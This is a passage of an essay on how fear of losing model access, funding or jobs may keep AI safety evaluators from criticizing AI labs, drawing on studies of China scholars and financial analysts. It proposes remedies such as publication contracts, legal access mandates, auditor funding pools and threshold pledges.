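These are upper limits, not best guesses. Someone who initially considered every risk from 0 to 100% equally likely would estimate a risk of 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, after seeing 20 critics keep their access. Someone who already had good reason to think labs tolerate criticism would estimate a lower risk. But the real record has far fewer than 20 cases. Even a generous count includes only four dependent critics who suffered no known penalty (METR, its Redwood collaborator and the two GovAI researchers), which gives an upper limit of about 53%.

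METR's many publications add little to that number. Its objections in May, its review in October and its two reports in November all tested how one company treats one evaluator. If Anthropic had decided to tolerate METR, it would probably have tolerated all of them, so they count as little more than a single case.

Small risks can also accumulate over many publications. An evaluator that runs a 4% risk of losing access each time it criticizes a lab has about a one-in-three chance of losing access at some point over ten critical reports, if the risks are independent. A director could reasonably accept the risk from a single report and still worry about the cumulative risk.

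### China scholars

Foreign scholars of China need visas, archives and interviews that Chinese officials can refuse them, and they have long debated whether this makes their colleagues timid. Sheena Greitens and Rory Truex surveyed more than 500 of these scholars for *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2020), asking about both penalties from officials and the scholars' own caution.

About 9% of respondents said that in the previous ten years the authorities had "taken them for tea", meaning that officials had interviewed them, often as a warning. About 5% reported some difficulty getting a visa. Of those who did archival research, 26% said an archive had denied them access. Nearly 70% agreed that self-censorship was a concern in their field.

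Respondents also reported changing their own work. About half had described a project differently while in China, roughly a quarter had moved a project away from its most sensitive aspects, and around 15% had abandoned a project, about three times as many as had had trouble with a visa. Some of these changes were probably sensible ways to protect the people they interviewed.

Most of the fear could still have been rational. A scholar who can't enter China may have to start a new career, so even a small risk could justify dropping a project. The caution also helps keep the number of penalties down, since officials have no reason to punish a scholar for a project that was dropped.

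The 5% figure is an average over all the scholars in the survey, including those who study subjects that no official minds. If a third of them worked on sensitive topics and that third had all the visa trouble, their risk would be 15%. On the other hand, scholars can have trouble with a visa or an archive for reasons unrelated to anything they wrote. Chinese archives have restricted many files for everyone, so the 26% figure doesn't measure how often scholars lose access because of their criticism.

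Small obstacles were much more common than exclusion from the country. AI evaluators may face a similar pattern, with labs rarely shutting anyone out but often withholding a document or narrowing a project. Evaluators have less to fear from the penalties, because a lab can't detain them or threaten the people they interviewed. But they depend on a few managers, who may take criticism more personally than visa officials would.

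The 70% figure is also a reason for caution about reports that AI safety organizations are afraid. It is the share of scholars who thought self-censorship was a problem in their field, not the share who censored themselves. If scholars had all heard the same few stories about colleagues losing their visas, most could have agreed that there was a problem even if only a small minority censored themselves.

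### Financial analysts

Analysts at banks and brokers advise investors on whether to buy or sell a company's shares, and they value conversations with the company's managers. Lawrence Brown and colleagues surveyed 365 of them for *Inside the "Black Box" of Sell-Side Financial Analysts* (2015). More than half said that at least five times a year they had direct contact with the chief executive or finance chief of a typical company they covered. A manager who dislikes a report can stop taking the analyst's calls, much as an AI lab can stop inviting an evaluator.

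Thousands of stock analysts publish dated recommendations ranging from "buy" to "sell", so researchers can test whether the critical ones lose access. William Mayew did this in a 2008 study of earnings calls, where managers discuss their company's results and choose who may ask questions. Analysts with more favorable recommendations were more likely to get to ask one. Less prestigious analysts became less likely to get a question after downgrading a company, but Mayew found no such drop for prestigious analysts.

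This result should worry small evaluators. METR resembles the prestigious analyst, whom managers can't ignore without investors noticing. If labs behave as those managers did, METR could keep its access after publishing many critical reports, while a new group with four employees could lose its access after one. The smaller group could then infer almost nothing about its own risk from METR's experience.

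Analysts may see another analyst's penalty as a warning. In another 2008 study, James Westphal and Michael Clement surveyed analysts and executives. Nearly two-thirds of the analysts had received favors from executives, such as an introduction or help with a job. Those who downgraded a company after bad news tended to lose favors and personal access, and analysts who knew this had happened to a colleague were less likely to downgrade a company themselves. A few penalties can therefore keep many people quiet, which is another reason a low rate of punishment doesn't prove that fear has little effect.

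The penalty for criticism also depends on the rules. In 2000 American regulators adopted Regulation FD, which bars companies from giving important information to favored analysts before everyone else. Shuping Chen and Dawn Matsumoto found in 2006 that before the rule, analysts who issued more favorable recommendations went on to make relatively more accurate forecasts. After the rule, that advantage disappeared. Managers had probably been rewarding friendly analysts with information until the rule limited what they could share in private.

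Analysts in Brown's survey also said that a forecast or recommendation well below everyone else's often raised their credibility with the investors they served. An evaluator can likewise gain credibility from a report that a lab dislikes, particularly if the evaluator's donors value independence, as METR's seem to. But an analyst who loses touch with one company's managers can still study its published accounts and cover dozens of other companies. An evaluator has only a handful of frontier labs to work with, and no public records showing how an unreleased model behaves.

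Company managers do penalize critics, then, at least the less prominent ones. We can't assume the effect is the same size at AI labs, because losing the chance to ask a question on a conference call matters much less than losing access to a model. But the comparison makes it harder to believe that AI companies wouldn't be tempted to penalize critics too.

### Which fears look realistic

How much reason an evaluator has to fear that a lab will deny it access to unreleased models depends on how prominent the evaluator is and what it concludes. METR has little reason to expect Anthropic to cut off its access over a careful technical objection, since that access grew after METR had raised several. A small evaluator has more reason to worry. Anthropic already works with SecureBio and Accenture as well as METR, and it is in early discussions with other organizations, so it could drop a lesser-known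 critic and still say truthfully that outsiders test its models. There is too little evidence to say how likely critics are to lose access at OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Evaluators are right to expect trouble getting internal information, though labs more often redact some of it or call off a planned check than refuse completely. Labs have commercial reasons to withhold much of this information, so they may do so even if the evaluator has been polite. Staying quiet may therefore gain an organization less access than a cautious director hopes.

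The fear of losing free tokens looks the least justified. None of the cases involves a lab withdrawing them, and organizations can also pay to use released models. Free use of an unreleased model is different because it depends on the lab granting access to that model.

A public critic can still get a hearing from a lab, as Amodei's reply to Calvin shows. Private trust is probably easier to lose. A manager who used to discuss plans informally with a policy group might stop after reading its open letter, without anyone else at the company noticing. Groups that rely mainly on private persuasion have some reason to fear this, although there is no documented case of it happening.

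Trainees who hope to work at a lab fear that criticizing it will hurt their chances, which is plausible but untested. A recruiter can pass over one applicant among hundreds without giving a reason, and a junior researcher lacks the reputation that protected Jan Leike when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. Their position is similar to that of the less prestigious analysts.

There is no record yet of how criticizing labs affects donations from their employees. A donor with hundreds of groups to choose from can easily skip one that annoyed them, so some critics will probably lose gifts they would otherwise have received, while others gain support from employees who share their worries. Campaign groups that take no money from anyone connected to a lab can ignore this risk, but after 2025 they have to allow for legal bills.

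## Ways to make criticism less costly

A safety organization would find it easier to criticize a lab if the lab could take less away from it, or if other organizations spoke at the same time. People have proposed remedies of both kinds. Few have a track record in AI safety, so the arguments for most of them depend on how they are expected to change incentives.

### The right to publish

Before testing starts, an evaluator and a lab can agree by contract on what the evaluator may publish. METR's agreements for its early 2026 exercise did this in part, but they still let companies redact their own information or withdraw without public notice. A stronger contract might give the lab 30 days to request redactions, limit them to trade secrets and security details, and let the evaluator announce that a lab had withdrawn. It could also let the evaluator say whether the redacted material would change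 a reader's conclusions. Such a statement would have been useful in October, when Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Even a perfect right to publish covers only the current project, because a lab can honor every term and then not invite the evaluator back. A contract lasting several years would help by guaranteeing some future access whatever the evaluator wrote. In the earlier example, an evaluator with 100 units of access did best to stay quiet once the risk of losing it passed 4%. If a contract guaranteed 60 of those units, only 40 would be at risk, and the evaluator would do best to stay quiet only once the risk passed 10%.

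Labs might respond by showing evaluators less, since a manager who can't block an embarrassing finding has a reason to keep outsiders away from the systems most likely to produce one. Still, four of the largest developers accepted METR's 2026 terms, so labs will give up some control in return for a report that people trust. Evaluators could also insist on a common contract, so that a lab couldn't reject one group's terms and find another group with weaker ones. But a new evaluator desperate for its first project would be tempted to accept weaker terms.

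### A safe harbor for outside research

Researchers can test AI models already on sale without an invitation, but they need an account, which the company can close. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies commit to a legal safe harbor, under which they would not sue people for good-faith research that followed their rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and a technical safe harbor, under which they would not suspend accounts for that research. When it was published, leading companies' terms of service prohibited outsiders from testing for most sensitive flaws, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal.

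The proposal grew partly out of informal discussions among its authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who waited to see what happened to the first person who tried something, or who chose milder tests to avoid trouble. They also reported a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its research access program, though they acknowledged that a backlog could explain some unanswered applications.

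People who want to misuse a model could call their work research and claim the same protection. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits decide which researchers qualify, or at least give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. Leaving the decision to a university would also make it harder for a company to favor researchers who share its values.

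The best-documented improvements since 2024 have been in the access that companies give to evaluators they choose. METR's employee-like access at Anthropic, for example, goes much deeper than an ordinary account. A safe harbor would give shallower access to anyone who followed the rules. It would do little for an evaluator that needs an unreleased model, but it could help a university group with no contacts at any lab.

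### Access required by law

A law could take the decision about access away from the lab. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued for this in a September letter to Senate leaders, writing that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow" and that audits must be mandatory and independent.

Of the three main bills on frontier AI in Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would do the most to guarantee access. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deployed them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would rely instead on independent verification organizations. A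 House draft from June took a similar approach. According to LawAI, which analyzes AI law, it would put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, in charge of the auditing companies and authorize $100 million a year for the center.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government's own evaluators a legal right to test models, so they wouldn't need a lab's goodwill. METR and Apollo Research wouldn't get that right, but they might benefit indirectly, because the public would depend less on what they felt able to publish. They could benefit more directly from the other two bills if they qualified as verification organizations.

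Legal access would also make evaluators more dependent on the government. An official who wants the AI industry to grow could bury a bad report, and evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to like the people there. One safeguard is to have more than one regulator. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the SAFE AI Act's sponsors, called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so states could add their own evaluators.

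None of this will help an evaluator deciding what to publish next spring. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Auditors that labs choose and pay

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They also aim to have independent board committees meet by the end of January to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

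These auditors will be more secure than METR in one way, because a company that has promised the White House an auditor can't easily go without one. But the company can replace an auditor it dislikes, so the promise protects auditing more than any particular auditor. An auditor that loses a client also loses its fee, whereas METR takes no money from labs. Having several clients would only partly reduce this risk. If one of an auditor's six equal clients left over a harsh report, the auditor would lose about 17% of its income, but the other five might read the report and leave too. Overall, an auditor chosen and paid by the lab is probably more dependent on it than METR is.

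Anthropic's draft bill would address part of this problem. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from labs if it did not depend on their results. Like Apollo's rule, this would not stop a lab from hiring someone else the next year. The bill's reporting requirement would help evaluators more, because it is easier to stay on good terms with a lab after reporting it if the law required the report. Anyone who found an imminent risk of certain catastrophes would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. But the requirement would apply only to extreme dangers, such as a biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, so most criticism would still be optional.

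AI companies could pay into a common fund, from which a neutral body would hire auditors and assign them for fixed terms. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this would make audits more accurate. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) gave some plants randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that a second team might recheck their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

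A second team can recheck a pollution reading more easily than a judgment that a model is safe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that third-party audits of severe risks rely on methods that do not yet exist. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Vaguer methods give an auditor more room to please a client. Auditors could start with facts that a second team can check, such as whether a lab ran the tests it promised.

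Someone also has to decide who is qualified to audit AI. Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, but Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would probably benefit from strict entry requirements for auditors.

### More funders and longer grants

An organization can reduce its dependence on a funder by finding others, but this doesn't lower the amount it should expect to lose by publishing criticism. Suppose a critical report has a 5% chance of driving away any given donor. A group with one donor has a 5% chance of losing its whole budget. A group with five equal donors who decide independently has about a 23% chance of losing at least one, but almost no chance of losing all five. The expected loss is 5% of the budget in both cases, but the group with five donors can survive the likely losses, and survival is probably what a director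 worries about most.

Having several donors protects a group less if the donors are alike. Five Anthropic employees who own the same shares and talk to one another might all stop giving after the same report. A group that wanted real protection would need donors who didn't share an interest in one lab's success.

Some organizations could limit how much they take from any one source, but a strict limit would be hard to meet. A group that receives $3 million from its largest funder and caps each source at 20% of its budget would have to raise another $12 million elsewhere or accept less from that funder. Few small groups could do either in a field where Coefficient Giving provides so much of the money. A limit that tightened as a group grew would be more realistic.

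Donors can also give to a pooled fund, where a committee chooses the recipients. A donor annoyed by one group's report could then punish that group only by leaving the fund, which would also hurt groups the donor liked. But every applicant would have to please the committee, so a single large pool could make the field more cautious. Several pools with different committees would reduce that risk.

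Longer grants delay a group's worries about renewal. A group with a five-year grant can publish freely in the second year but may become careful again in the fifth. It could avoid this by staggering its grants so that only a fifth of its income came up for renewal each year. Funders may reasonably object that long grants also protect bad work. They could keep the right to cancel for misconduct or missed deadlines, but not over a group's opinions.

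Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust what an organization publishes, though it doesn't make the organization less dependent. Most disclosures cover money a group has already received. Dan Hendrycks reported fears about future funding, so disclosures would be more useful if they also covered pending applications and any hopes of donations from a lab's staff. A group might not want to publicize an application that could fail, but it could disclose it privately to an outside reviewer.

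### Signing together

In a threshold pledge, an organizer collects signatures in confidence and publishes them only if enough people sign. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter similarly charges backers only if a project reaches its goal.

Suppose 30 groups agree with a letter criticizing a lab, but each will sign only if at least 15 others do. If the organizer publishes names as they arrive, nobody signs, because the first group would be alone. Yet if all 30 signed, each would be satisfied, because 29 others had signed too. Both outcomes are stable, and the groups can't move from the first to the second by signing one at a time.

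Suppose 30 organizations would each sign a letter criticizing an AI company if at least 15 others did. A threshold pledge lets them act together, because the organizer promises to publish the letter only if 16 or more sign. An organization that signs then risks nothing if the letter falls short, and has at least 15 co-signatories if it is published. The letter can still be published if up to 14 of the 30 change their minds.

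Groups can require different numbers of other signers, as long as each states its own minimum on the form. Suppose 10 groups need 5 others, 10 need 15, and 10 need 25. If all 30 sign, every minimum is met. If six of the groups that need 25 refuse to take part, 24 groups remain, and the other four that need 25 have only 23 others each. The organizer removes those four and publishes the remaining 20 names, because each of those groups has 19 others and needs no more than 15.

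A pledge is a good remedy for pluralistic ignorance because the groups learn how many others agree at the moment they speak. It only partly protects them from a lab that retaliates. If a lab excluded two signatories at random from its next projects, each signatory would face a 12.5% risk if there were 16 of them and about 7% if there were 30. An evaluator that tolerates only a 4% risk would need 50 signatories. A lab would probably not choose at random, though, since it could exclude a small evaluator more easily than a famous one.

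When a letter will be published only if enough groups sign it, the main danger is a leak. If 12 groups signed and someone published the list early, those groups would be exposed without the number of co-signers they had required. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, or any other organizer with a stake in the letter, would be a poor choice to hold the names. A law firm could hold them and delete them if too few groups signed. The organizer should also promise in advance to announce a failure. Otherwise, the public would hear only about letters that succeeded and would overestimate how many groups agreed with such letters.

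A letter about the whole industry may need no threshold. FAR.AI, a technical research nonprofit, openly signed the September letter to the Senate, which accused leading AI companies of breaking the public's trust but named none of them. Such a letter is less likely to offend any one lab, but lawmakers also learn less from it about each company.

### Promises not to retaliate

A lab could publicly promise that no one will lose access, credits, fellowships, jobs or grants for criticizing it. Dario Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin was fairly close to this in tone. He welcomed criticism, writing that it "benefits the public to have people whose job is to scrutinize" frontier AI companies (quoted by Mowshowitz). But he didn't promise anything about how Anthropic would treat critics when choosing evaluators or fellows.

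A promise like this is hard to check, since a lab can almost always give another reason for turning someone down. Labs also change their voluntary commitments, as Anthropic did when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. For these reasons, a skeptical director might reasonably ignore a promise made in a blog post.

The lab could make its promise more believable by giving a written reason for each refusal and letting an outside reviewer compare how it treats critics and other applicants. The comparison would require many requests. Suppose a lab refused 30% of requests from other applicants and 45% from critics. With 50 requests from each group, a gap that large could easily be due to chance. With 100 from each, it would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Most labs may not receive that many requests in a year, so the reviewer might need to combine data from several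 years or several labs.

A guarantee that takes effect automatically would be easier to check. For example, a lab could promise every current evaluator its current level of access for another 12 months, whatever it publishes, and a year's notice before withdrawing that policy. If the guarantee covered only evaluators that publish critical reports, some might add a token criticism just to keep their access.

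A lab can make promises about its matching funds, but not about how its employees spend their own money or whom they invite to lunch. Anthropic could promise to match an employee's gift to a hostile campaign group on the same terms as a gift to any other eligible charity, if its program allowed such gifts.

### Anonymous criticism

An anonymous critic avoids some of these risks without needing a lab's promise. But in a small field, the content of a criticism can identify its author. If an anonymous post contained details that only METR's small team inside Anthropic had seen, the company would suspect that team. It might also blame the wrong people. Removing all the identifying details would often mean removing the evidence as well.

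Readers have good reason to discount an anonymous accusation, because they can't tell whether the author is an evaluator, a disappointed job applicant or an employee of a rival lab. Anonymity also doesn't release anyone from a confidentiality agreement. Anonymous criticism works better when someone trustworthy knows who the critic is, as when a journalist checks a source's identity or a regulator receives a confidential report.

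### Remedies for fear and for conformity

Publication contracts, longer grants and access required by law all reduce what a critic stands to lose. If organizations stay silent because they fear those losses, these measures should make them more outspoken. They would do less for a group that needs nothing from a lab but doesn't want to be the only one complaining. A threshold pledge or an anonymous poll of the field would help that group most.

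Some remedies make sense whether self-censorship comes from fear or from conformity. Chen lists the reforms that Jonathon Penney, who favors the conformity account, proposes for society in general, including less legal uncertainty, fewer threats aimed at individuals, and limits on institutional power. Someone who thinks fear is the cause would want most of these too. A safe harbor, for instance, lowers the chance of a penalty and also shows researchers what kind of testing others consider acceptable.

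Evaluators could also change the norm without any lab's permission by including a standard section for disagreements with the company in every evaluation report. An evaluator would then no longer have to decide whether raising a disagreement was rude, and leaving the section blank would become unusual. Some evaluators might fill it with trivial complaints, but readers could compare what different evaluators had written about the same lab.
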